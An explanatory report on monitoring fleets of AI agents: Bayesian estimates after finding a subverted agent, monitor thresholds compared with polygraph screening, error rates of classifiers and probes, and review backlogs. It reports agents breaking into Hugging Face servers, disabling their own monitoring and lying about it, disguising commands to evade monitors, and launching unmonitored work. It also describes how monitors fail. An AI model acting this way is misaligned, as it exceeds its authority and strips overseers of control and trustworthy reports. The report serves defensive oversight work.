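Suppose an organisation believes that either its agents go wrong separately, each with a 0.1% chance, or a common cause has subverted half the fleet. It gives the common cause a 1% chance. It then picks one agent at random, examines it thoroughly and finds that it is subverted.

Before the examination, the chance that any one agent was subverted was the sum of two parts, one for each possibility:

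(0.01 × 0.5) + (0.99 × 0.001) = 0.005 + 0.00099 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%

The common cause contributes 0.005 of that total. Once the organisation knows that the agent is subverted, the chance of a common cause is the common cause's share of the total:

0.005 / 0.00599 ≈ 0.835, or about 83%

That leaves a chance of about 16.5% that agents are going wrong separately. The chance that the next randomly chosen agent is subverted is then:

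(0.835 × 0.5) + (0.165 × 0.001) ≈ 0.418, or about 42%

Finding one subverted agent has raised the chance of a common cause from 1% to 83%, and the chance that the next agent is subverted from 0.6% to 42%. The increases are so large because a random check finds a subverted agent half the time if something the agents share is subverted, but only one time in a thousand if there is no such common cause. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 500.

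The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Prior chance of a common cause | Share of fleet it subverts | Separate rate | Chance of a common cause after one discovery | Chance that the next agent is subverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 83% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 34% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 34% | 17% |

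Nobody has a well-founded figure for the prior. The incidents of 2026 make 1% look reasonable for agents in cybersecurity tests with their safeguards reduced, but it may be much too high for ordinary office work. Even with a prior of 0.01%, finding one subverted agent makes the next agent more than twenty times as likely to be subverted as before.

The calculation also assumes that the organisation chose the agent at random. If it had searched all 10,000 agents, it would expect to find about ten subverted ones even without a common cause, so finding at least one would be almost no help in judging whether there was one. The number found would be useful evidence, because separate failures could plausibly explain ten subverted agents but not thousands.

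A thorough examination is also much stronger evidence than an alert, because an alert might well be false. If the organisation knew only that the monitor in the earlier example had flagged a randomly chosen agent, the chance of a common cause would rise from 1% to about 30%.

The organisation can learn more by examining further agents. In the original example, finding a second subverted agent at random would raise the chance of a common cause to over 99.9%. If the next ten agents all proved innocent instead, the chance would fall to about 0.5%, lower than where it started. But if the common cause reaches only 5% of the fleet, it would take about 78 innocent agents in a row to bring the chance back down to 1%. That 5% is close to the share of agents that found the message board, if OpenAI launched 20,000.

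Random checks are therefore inefficient for finding a common cause that affects a small part of a fleet. The organisation can find it faster by comparing agents that share something with the subverted one, such as a task or a message channel, with agents that do not. But the rate of subversion in a group chosen this way will be higher than in the whole fleet, so the organisation should not use it as the base rate for everyone.

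### Deciding what to suspect

An organisation that finds a subverted agent has to decide how widely to extend its suspicion. It may suspect only that run, an instruction or channel that several agents share, the account of the person operating them, or the model version.

| What to suspect | Evidence that points to it | Agents then in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | Other copies behave normally when they get the same material | Only that one |
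| A shared instruction or channel | Agents turned after reading the same file, memory or messages, whatever their model | Every agent that can read it |
| An operator's account | The subverted agents all worked for one account, while other people's agents on the same model behave normally | Every agent working for that account |
| A model version | Copies misbehave alike under different operators and instructions, while another version doing the same work does not | Every copy of that version |

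It is difficult to establish that a problem was confined to a single run, an explanation that is tempting because it puts the fewest agents in doubt. A model's output is partly random, so copies may behave well several times before one misbehaves. Ten normal replays are consistent with a model that misbehaves as often as a quarter of the time.

The July attack offers good evidence that the channel was a cause, because agents running on two different models joined soon after they found the board. But it was not the only cause. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on about 6 July, when it rebuilt the software service that agents had used to host it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running by the end of 8 July. Wiping the earlier board had not removed the unsolvable tasks or the agents' habits from training.

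Evidence about a model version is easy to misread. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The research model could have been far more prone to join, or OpenAI could simply have launched far more copies of it. The British test of seven models is more informative because they all faced the same challenge. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The number of misbehaving runs per model would be a better measure, though, because some of the 10 runs must have contributed more than one action. An organisation should also check whether the version misbehaves under all its settings or only some, since that affects whether it needs to withdraw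 the version entirely.

An operator's account deserves suspicion when the harmful requests come from it, as with the employee who tells an agent to hand over managers' salaries. But the name on an account does not prove who was using it. OpenAI found that in July its agents used Hugging Face users' login details that had leaked online. Suspecting an account also means suspecting a person, who has much more to lose than an agent, so an organisation should first look for evidence that does not depend on the account's name.

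A shared file and a weakness in the model can also work together. Suppose 45 of 50 agents were subverted after reading a shared file, while 50 copies of the same model that never opened it behaved normally. The file seems to be the cause, but the agents that opened it may have had harder tasks, as in July. The organisation can check by giving the file to randomly chosen copies in isolation, along with copies of a different model. If only copies of the original model are subverted, deleting the file will stop this attack, but the model will still have the weakness and another file could exploit it.

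## Choosing how sensitive the monitor should be

Lowering a monitor's threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. Government agencies that screen their staff with polygraphs face the same trade-off, and a 2003 scientific review calculated the consequences.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives advice on screening staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It calculates the results of a polygraph test at two thresholds for a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

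| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, investigators would have to find 8 spies among 1,606 people who failed. At the strict threshold, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but most of the spies would have passed. The strict test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

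Both columns assume a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The assumption is generous, since the National Research Council found a median index of 0.86 in laboratory experiments, most of which involved lying about a recent mock crime. Screening uses vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person, and the Council concluded that accuracy in screening is almost certainly lower.

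The committee called this an "unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies. It advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors can screen healthy people with imperfect tests because they usually have a more accurate test for those who test positive, but there is no such follow-up test for people who fail a polygraph. These figures support the FBI managers who refused random polygraph tests in 1994 for fear of false positives. The committee still accepted that polygraph screening may deter some spies and prompt some confessions, because people believe it works.

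Congress told the Department of Energy to revamp its polygraph programme in light of the review. The debate continued for years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the programme to ending polygraph screening.

### The same arithmetic in a fleet

Suppose a fleet completes 100,000 runs, 10 of them subverted. The monitor catches 80% of the subverted runs and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It raises 8 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are true. This monitor is much better than the committee's polygraph, which had to fail 16% of loyal employees to catch the same share of spies. Its alerts are still nearly as unreliable, because subverted runs are ten times rarer than spies were in the imaginary workforce.

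Catching more subverted runs would hardly improve precision. Even if the monitor caught all 10, 99% of its alerts would still be false. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more. The table shows this for a monitor whose detection rate stays at 80% of subverted runs.

| Innocent runs flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8 | 7% |
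| 0.01% | 10 | 8 | 44% |

To reach the lower rows, an organisation needs a monitor that is better at telling subverted runs from the rest, or more evidence about each run. Raising the threshold alone won't work, because the monitor would then catch fewer than eight subverted runs.

Even when each alert is weak evidence, a jump in the number of alerts can reveal a common cause. If such a cause subverted half the runs, this monitor would raise about 40,500 alerts instead of 1,000.

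Small error rates also add up over time. Suppose the monitor has a 0.1% chance of flagging an innocent agent on any one day. The chance that the agent goes 250 days, roughly a working year, without a flag is 0.999^250, or about 78%, so it has a 22% chance of at least one false alert. In a fleet of 10,000 long-running agents, about 2,200 innocent ones would be flagged at least once every year.

Many agents exist for only one task and never build up such a record, but the employee who launches them does. Someone who starts 20 runs a day, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alert, should expect five false alerts in 250 days and has less than a 1% chance of having none. If the organisation treats several alerts on one account as grounds for suspicion, it will suspect the people who use agents most.

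These calculations assume that false alerts are independent, but in practice they cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) describes simulations in which one AI agent pressed another, for up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret its operator had told it never to share. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scored the second agent just before each output. When the agent never gave in, the probe typically scored it 23 times. Raghav had set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless outputs. If errors at that rate had been independent, 69% of these innocent agents would have been flagged at least once, but only 59% were, because the flags tended to fall on the same agents.

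Clustering therefore spares some innocent agents, but it also means that an agent with one false alert is likely to get more. A third alert on the same agent may have the same innocent cause as the first two, so it should raise the organisation's suspicion much less than the first did.

### Weighing a false positive against a miss

The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that an agent is subverted, given all the evidence so far. Let F be the loss from acting against an innocent agent, and M the loss from leaving a subverted one alone.

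If the organisation acts, it expects to lose (1 − p) × F, because the agent may be innocent. If it does nothing, it expects to lose p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M gives the rule:

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The organisation should act when the odds that the agent is subverted exceed the harm from a false positive divided by the harm from a miss.

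F covers all the harm from a mistaken action, including halted work, lost reviewer time and lost staff goodwill. It can be very large when the action is taken against a person. The National Research Council counted the stalled careers of loyal employees and the loss of their potential contributions to national security. F also depends on the action, so pausing an agent and discarding its work have different thresholds.

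M is the harm that acting now would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm the agent does. If the agent has already sent the data out, stopping it may prevent very little harm.

Suppose that pausing an innocent agent costs $100 and missing a subverted one costs $50,000. F / M is then 1/500, so the organisation should pause any agent whose odds of being subverted are better than 1 to 500. In the fleet of 100,000 runs, the odds that a flagged agent is subverted are 8 to 1,000, or 1 to 125. Pausing all the flagged runs is therefore worthwhile, even though more than 99% of them are innocent, because it costs about $100,000 and prevents losses of $400,000. If the organisation discarded the flagged agents' work instead, at $1,000 each, the odds would have to be better than 1 to 50, so an alert alone would not be enough.

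The same calculation shows how the base rate affects the decision. Before the alert, the odds that a run was subverted were about 1 to 10,000. The monitor is 80 times as likely to flag a subverted run as an innocent one, so the alert multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio, giving 1 to 125. If subverted runs were ten times rarer, the same alert would give odds of only 1 to 1,250, and the organisation should not even pause the agent.

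An organisation that tunes a monitor without estimating the harm from misses and false positives still makes an assumption about how they compare. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tuned theirs to maximise the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, with a small penalty for computing cost. This treats one percentage point of either rate as equally valuable. But in a million runs with 100 subverted, one point of detection is one more subverted run caught, while one point of false positives is about 10,000 runs wrongly flagged. Their formula would then be right only if a miss did about 10,000 times as much harm as a false positive.

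### When the cost of a miss is uncertain or very large

The rule needs a figure for M, and often nobody has a good one. Suppose again that a mistaken pause costs $100. If a miss costs $10,000, the organisation should pause agents that have more than about a 1% chance of being subverted. If a miss costs $10 million, it should pause them at a chance of 1 in 100,000. That is lower than the base rate in the example, so the organisation should pause every agent before the monitor has checked any of them. Taken literally, the rule implies that the agents' work is not worth the risk, but it is more useful to reduce M by removing the access that makes such a loss possible.

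Rare disasters can also dominate the average cost of a miss. If 99% of misses cost $10,000 and 1% cost $1 billion, the average is about $10 million, almost all of it from the disasters. If only 0.01% of misses are disasters, the average falls to about $110,000. Nobody has observed enough of these disasters to know which of the two shares is closer, yet the thresholds they imply differ nearly a hundredfold.

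When the stakes are large enough, following the rule can lead to absurd decisions. Hanssen's spying contributed to hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, so suppose that a spy costs an agency $300 million and that wrongly dismissing a loyal employee costs $1 million. Under the rule, the agency should then dismiss anyone whose odds of being a spy are at least 1 to 300. An employee who fails the sensitive polygraph test has odds of 1 to 200, so the agency would dismiss all 1,606 people who fail.

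The calculation goes wrong partly because it counts the harm from each dismissal separately. An agency that dismissed 16% of its staff at once would suffer far more than 1,598 times the harm of one dismissal, since whole departments might stop working. The calculation also compares only dismissal and doing nothing, when the agency could investigate first. The same problems arise in a fleet if thousands of false alerts come in together, because the reviewers fall behind and each mistaken pause lasts longer.

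When the estimate of M is doubtful, an organisation can set the threshold by limiting false positives directly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) fixes the share of innocent runs that a monitor may flag, then compares how much misuse each monitor catches within that limit. An organisation whose reviewers can clear 100 false alerts in every 100,000 runs would set the limit at 0.1%. This is practical, but the organisation still has to consider how much harm a miss could do, because a limit that is too low for the harm at stake will let seriously harmful misuse through.

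The organisation can also calculate the threshold for the lowest and highest values of M it considers plausible. If an agent's odds are above both thresholds or below both, the uncertainty about M doesn't affect the decision. If the odds fall between the two, gathering more evidence about the agent is probably more useful than trying to refine the estimate of M.

### How accurate current monitors are

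AI monitors often do better than the polygraph in tests, but most tests contain far more bad behaviour than a real fleet would. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on 149 records of AI agents doing simulated office work, of which 81 were unsafe, through malice or carelessness. An AI auditor that checked every action flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones, so 89% of its alerts were correct. With the same error rates in a fleet with one subverted run in 10,000, about one alert in 1,450 would be correct.

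Zhang and colleagues also built a cheaper version that used simple rules to choose which actions the auditor examined. It flagged 72.8% of unsafe runs and 5.9% of safe ones. These detection rates are somewhat inflated, because the auditing model sometimes refused to read a record and the researchers counted each refusal as an alert. Of the cheaper version's 59 correct detections, 14 depended entirely on a refusal.

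The same study shows how much the alert rule matters. The monitor flagged a run after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious". When Zhang and colleagues dropped the "suspicious" condition, the full auditor's false positive rate fell from 11.8% to 7.4%, but its detection rate also fell, from 81.5% to 61.7%.

Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated records. When they allowed false positives on 10% of innocent runs, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of attacks in which a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. But in a fleet of 100,000 runs, that false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alerts.

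The monitors' performance on prompt injections depended greatly on what the researchers asked them to judge. A monitor that rated the intent of the whole conversation scored 0.52, little better than guessing, on the same scale where the polygraph scores 0.86. When the researchers asked it to rate the agent's own actions instead, it scored 0.985. But on most of the models tested, monitors that rated actions still raised false alerts in 28% to 48% of cases where the agent refused a harmful request.

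Raghav's probe scored 0.98 at picking out the output that was about to reveal the secret. It caught 31 of 38 leaks, and 24% of its flags were correct. Leaks made up about 2% of the outputs it examined. If only one output in 10,000 were a leak, about one flag in 670 would be correct. The probe also responded to disclosures the operator had allowed, so an agent that often shares such information legitimately would trigger many false alerts.

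A score of 0.98 also does not mean the probe is good enough to stop agents automatically. When Raghav raised the threshold until the probe flagged only about one innocent agent in 20, it caught just 10 of the 38 agents that leaked.

Long records can make a monitor worse than useless. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) artificially lengthened the records of agents working on a simulated bank transfer. Beyond 30,000 tokens (very roughly 20,000 words), standard monitors rated the innocent runs as more suspicious than the malicious ones. Changing the threshold cannot correct this, because any threshold the organisation chooses will flag innocent agents more readily than malicious ones.

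### Error rates in Claude Code's auto mode

Some of the most detailed published figures on a monitor in everyday use concern Claude Code, Anthropic's tool in which the Claude model writes and runs software. In the original mode, the user must approve each command or file change. In auto mode, another AI model, called the classifier, allows or blocks the riskier actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about it more carefully and can allow it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 invented attempts to steal data.

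| | Innocent actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 real actions came from agents that overreached while trying to help, not from subverted agents. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise. It represents about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%.

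If 100,000 actions include 10 dangerous ones, the second stage prevents about 8,100 mistaken blocks but lets through one additional dangerous action. By the decision rule, the second stage is worthwhile unless that miss does more harm than about 7,800 mistaken blocks. If 1,000 of the actions were dangerous, it would let through about 100 additional dangerous actions, and the threshold would fall to about 77 mistaken blocks per miss.

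Anthropic has limited the disruption a mistaken block causes. Claude receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task, and the session stops for a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If every block ended the session, even a false-positive rate of 0.4% would mistakenly end about 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human approval. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Still, they rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more earlier requests, which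 suggests that habit was a large part of the problem.

Other results in the same announcement are less informative about the classifier. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, these attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had very little left to stop. A separate test with Apollo Research used invented attacks designed to be hard to catch. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against expecting similar miss rates in ordinary use.

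A summary on besthub.dev, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports much less favourable results from a stress test on 253 actions. Auto mode failed to block 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. The miss rate was high partly because auto mode allows edits to files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, but it was still 70% among the kinds of action that the classifier does check. This second-hand summary deserves less weight than Anthropic's own detailed figures, though Anthropic also chose its test cases. Miss rates for this product range from about 6% to 81% depending on the test, so an organisation cannot assume that any of them applies to its own fleet.

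### Setting the threshold again when conditions change

A threshold that works on one set of runs may fail on another. Raghav chose a threshold using the same episodes used to train the probe, aiming to flag about 5% of innocent agents, but it flagged 29% of them in new episodes. The cheaper monitor that Zhang and colleagues built wrongly flagged 5.9% of safe runs in their final test but 24.2% in an earlier check, which included harmless runs that repeatedly looked suspicious. An organisation should therefore set the threshold using recent runs from its own fleet that were not used to train the monitor.

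The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure. Nearly all runs are innocent, so the share of ordinary runs that raise an alert is close to the false-positive rate, at least unless a common cause has subverted many of them. The miss rate is much harder to measure because an organisation knows of few subverted runs. If a monitor catches 8 of 10 known cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Deliberate tests can supply more cases, but the results in auto mode show how much the measured miss rate depends on who designs the tests.

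The miss rate may also rise as models improve. In October, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems still seemed relatively bad at concealing misconduct, and that recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in the systems' reasoning and logs. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. An organisation that installs a new model should therefore test for misses again, even if the number of alerts has stayed the same.

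## Reviewing the alerts with limited time and people

In the fleet of 100,000 runs, the monitor raises 8 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, and someone has to tell them apart. The organisation can sort the alerts by severity, put them through a second, more careful check, give those that remain to human reviewers, and record a decision to close each case.

### Sorting alerts by severity

Reviewers should start with the alert where delay would do the most harm on average, even if another alert is more likely to be true. Suppose one alert has a 10% chance of being true and threatens $10,000 of harm, while another has a 1% chance and threatens $1 million. Ignoring the first costs $1,000 on average and ignoring the second costs $10,000, so the second should come first. An alert about a paused agent can usually wait, because the agent can do no more harm while it is paused.

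Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that two agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring during routine engineering work. No automatic system stopped either run, and OpenAI rated neither case P0, the top severity level and the only one that pages its security team immediately. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

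Tampering that weakens monitoring makes every later problem harder to detect, so these cases deserve a higher rank than a scale based on immediate damage would give them. Such a scale would rank them low because the agents stole nothing and broke no product.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and removes 95% of the false ones:

True alerts left: 8 × 0.90 = 7.2

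False alerts left: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

Adding the second check raises precision from 0.8% to about 13%. If each alert takes a reviewer half an hour, review time falls from 504 hours to 29. But the organisation misses about one more subverted run, because the two checks together catch 72% of subverted runs instead of 80%.

These rates are realistic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's auto mode, the second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's mistaken blocks and kept about 89% of its correct blocks of unauthorised actions.

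The gain is much smaller if both checks make the same mistakes. Suppose an innocent agent copies a lot of customer data because that is its job, and the monitor flags this as theft. A second check that runs on the same model and reads the same record may well flag it too. The table assumes that the second check always repeats some of the monitor's mistakes and removes 95% of the other false alerts.

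| False alerts that both checks get wrong | False alerts left | Precision | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 13% | 29 |
| 10% | 145 | 5% | 76 |
| 30% | 335 | 2% | 171 |
| 60% | 620 | 1% | 314 |

Even a 10% overlap more than doubles the reviewers' work. In experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, agents on the same model usually failed together, and their failures were less correlated when they ran on different models. This is a reason to run the second check on a different model. OpenAI applies several monitors to each run of its internal coding agents, including some based on older models.

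A second check of only the alerts cannot find the two subverted runs that the monitor missed. Reviewers could look for them in a random sample of the unflagged runs, but with two among about 99,000, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 2% chance of including one. Sampling is much better at exposing a shared flaw. If a fault in the model had subverted half the runs and stopped the monitor from flagging any of them, about half the sample would be subverted, so twenty runs would be enough, provided the reviewers could recognise the problem.

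### How a backlog forms

The reviewers' daily workload is the number of alerts each day multiplied by the time each one takes. If the fleet completes its 100,000 runs every day, the second check leaves about 57 alerts a day, or 29 hours of work. Four reviewers working eight hours each can clear 64 alerts. Without the second check, the organisation would need 63 reviewers.

Suppose a new model then raises the number of alerts to 80 a day. The team falls behind by 16 alerts each day, and after 20 working days it has 320 waiting. A new alert now waits five working days for review. If the organisation corrects the monitor and the number returns to 57 a day, the backlog shrinks by only seven alerts a day, so the reviewers need about nine weeks to clear it.

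Queues also form when reviewers have enough time on average, because alerts arrive unevenly. In a simple model with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait is

handling time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With half-hour reviews, the average wait is 30 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 4.5 hours at 90% and 9.5 hours at 95%. An organisation that keeps its reviewers almost fully occupied therefore saves on salaries but gives subverted agents longer to act.

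The organisation could not afford enough reviewers to handle a large common-cause subversion one alert at a time. If half the runs were subverted, the monitor and the second check would together leave about 36,000 alerts, which would take the team of four more than two years to review. But nearly all of those alerts would be true, which the reviewers could discover by reading 20 at random. The organisation could then stop the affected runs as a group.

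### How long it takes to clear a person

After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI began requiring polygraph tests of employees with access to sensitive information. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Response to Unresolved Results* (2018) examined how the Bureau dealt with test results that raised a security concern. On average, 357 days passed between the start of an investigation and a decision on the employee's security clearance. In the 53 employee cases that the inspectors timed, the investigation took 9 to 940 days, and the decision that followed took 1 to 613 days.

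Employees generally kept their access while they waited. A spy who failed the test could therefore have continued stealing secrets for about a year, and a loyal employee could have spent that year under suspicion. If cases take that long to resolve and 100 new ones arrive each year, about 98 are open at any time.

Hiring more investigators would have solved only part of the problem. DOJ OIG found that the unit responsible did not always use all the relevant information the FBI held, and that some examination reports did not explain their results. The FBI also had no central system for tracking these cases. It had similarly failed to bring together the warning signs about Hanssen. The FBI accepted all eight of DOJ OIG's recommendations.

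*Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job*, an article on a recruitment site for people with security clearances, cites older Defense Department figures that suggest how such cases usually end. Of 8,512 people who took a counterintelligence polygraph in the 2002 fiscal year, 267 did not get a favourable result. Officials later cleared 247 of them, and the other 20 cases were still open when the department's report for that year closed. Even if all 20 had proved to be spies, the test's precision would have been only 7.5%. Being cleared does not prove innocence, but these results are consistent with the National Research Council's warning that most people who fail are loyal.

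The United States also relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of official and commercial records raise alerts about people who hold clearances or other positions of trust. ExecutiveGov reports that about 948,000 employees of private companies are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 3.8 million people overall. If only 1% of them set off an alert in a year, officials would have 38,000 to review. The agency that runs the system has had trouble reaching some of the people concerned, and unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new posts, so an alert can harm someone before anyone has decided whether it matters.

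The government's quarterly *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* includes measures of how many of these alerts officials have assessed and what share told them something that no one, including the employee, had already reported. That share is a useful measure of whether the system adds information, but not of its precision, because an alert can tell officials something new and still be harmless.

Official figures on vetting may also be wrong. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that more than 60% of the data it reviewed on the clearance process were unreliable, and that 86% of the figures on how long agencies took were inaccurate.

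### When reviewers stop believing the alerts

People who see many false alerts may begin to dismiss them without much thought, a problem known as alert fatigue. A reviewer who closed all 1,008 of the monitor's alerts unread would be right more than 99% of the time, so an organisation cannot tell from a reviewer's overall accuracy whether they are still paying attention.

The closest evidence from AI agents is Anthropic's test of human approval in Claude Code, where testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after answering many earlier requests. The testers were not trained to investigate alerts, so the effect may be larger or smaller for professional reviewers.

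If reviewers' fatigue is strong enough, a more sensitive monitor can make an organisation catch fewer subverted agents. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of true alerts when they read 57 alerts a day but only half when they read 300. Lowering the threshold might raise the number of true alerts from seven to eight, but reviewers would recognise only four of them instead of about six.

An organisation can measure how often reviewers recognise subversion by mixing records of known cases into the queue. Two such records a day would add only an hour to the team's 29 hours of work and would provide about 40 results a month. The records have to resemble real cases closely, or the reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

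A reviewer can also investigate an alert properly and still make the wrong decision. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced it to agents that were using a message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

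The staff followed the alert to its source but underestimated how serious it was, so this was probably not alert fatigue. Whether their mistake was reasonable depends partly on how many similar alerts had proved harmless. According to OpenAI, the alert that finally led it to respond came on 19 July, eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

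### Closing an alert

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, says that when OpenAI's monitor flags an agent, the company should halt further actions, keep the records, and have the person responsible for the task compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. A flag calls for this review but does not establish that the agent or its user did anything wrong.

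In some configurations the monitor can stop the conversation, and there is no general way to resume it, so a mistaken stop can be more disruptive than the simple pause in the earlier examples. The monitor also works alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance, so the agent may have already done something harmful before it is stopped. A reviewer who confirms an alert still has to find out what the agent changed.

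Sometimes it is clear what an agent did but not why. In one of OpenAI's internal cases, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent eventually began to reply with hostile instructions, including one that would have deleted the user's login keys. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused, while some outside readers thought it was seriously trying to make the requests stop.

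Reviewers should record why they closed a case as well as what they decided. If the same behaviour appears in 50 other runs, later reviewers can reconsider the explanation. Recorded reasons also help an organisation improve its monitor. If 200 false alerts all came from agents that copy customer data as part of their job, one change to the monitor could save the reviewers 100 hours.

### What a count of zero can show

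OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which the company described in March 2026, is the largest published example of such a review system. It raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about seven a day, few enough for people to read every one. None of the tens of millions of runs set off an alert at the highest severity. OpenAI sends the more serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

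The monitor, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and actions. It caught agents disguising commands to get past other monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no case of sabotage or scheming.

How reassuring this is depends on the monitor's detection rate, d. If there were k serious cases and the monitor had the same independent chance of catching each, the chance that it caught none would be

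(1 − d)^k

The table gives the smallest number of cases that would have had at least a 95% chance of producing an alert. The last column assumes 20 million runs.

| Detection rate | Cases | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 10% | 29 | 1 in 690,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1 in 67,000 |

If the monitor would have caught even a tenth of serious cases, a count of zero is good evidence that they were very rare. But it would not rule out a few dozen, which could be enough to do great harm.

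Zero alerts cannot show what the detection rate is. The monitor's success with cases that employees reported cannot show it either, because an agent trying to avoid detection would be harder to catch. If many agents hid their misconduct in the same successful way, the monitor would miss all of them, and the formula's assumption that their chances of being caught are independent would fail. Tests with deliberately concealed misconduct give a better estimate, but only for the methods the testers think of.

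The count also covers only the runs that OpenAI monitored. Its monitoring system did not cover less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic, but out of 20 million runs, that could still be up to 20,000 runs. Most of this uncovered traffic came from unusual or local set-ups, so the monitored runs may be a poor guide to it. The system also did not cover the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

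Agents can also create new gaps. In one of the October cases, the monitor kept recording its findings but no human received the alerts. Zorz adds that OpenAI has seen several cases where a monitored agent launched other work with monitoring turned off. An organisation that relies on a low count therefore needs to check separately that its monitors are running and that people are receiving their alerts. It can do this by triggering a harmless test alert in each kind of work every day.

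### Using AI to investigate

Some records are too long for a person to read. Many of the transcripts from the July attack ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, one million tokens would take a person about 45 hours to read. A reviewer with half an hour for each alert can read only a small part of such a record, and often has to depend on an AI system to choose which part.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI in this way. They examined about 1,300 transcripts in six days at OpenAI, using roughly $400,000 of model time, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, investigating 57 alerts would cost over $17,000 a day. Ordinary alerts should cost much less, because most records are shorter and the team was reconstructing a whole incident that included more than 70,000 messages and files.

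The AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages. Their reports were often hard to understand and failed to highlight the most important findings. The analysts also made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of those errors, but no human team could have covered so much material in six days.

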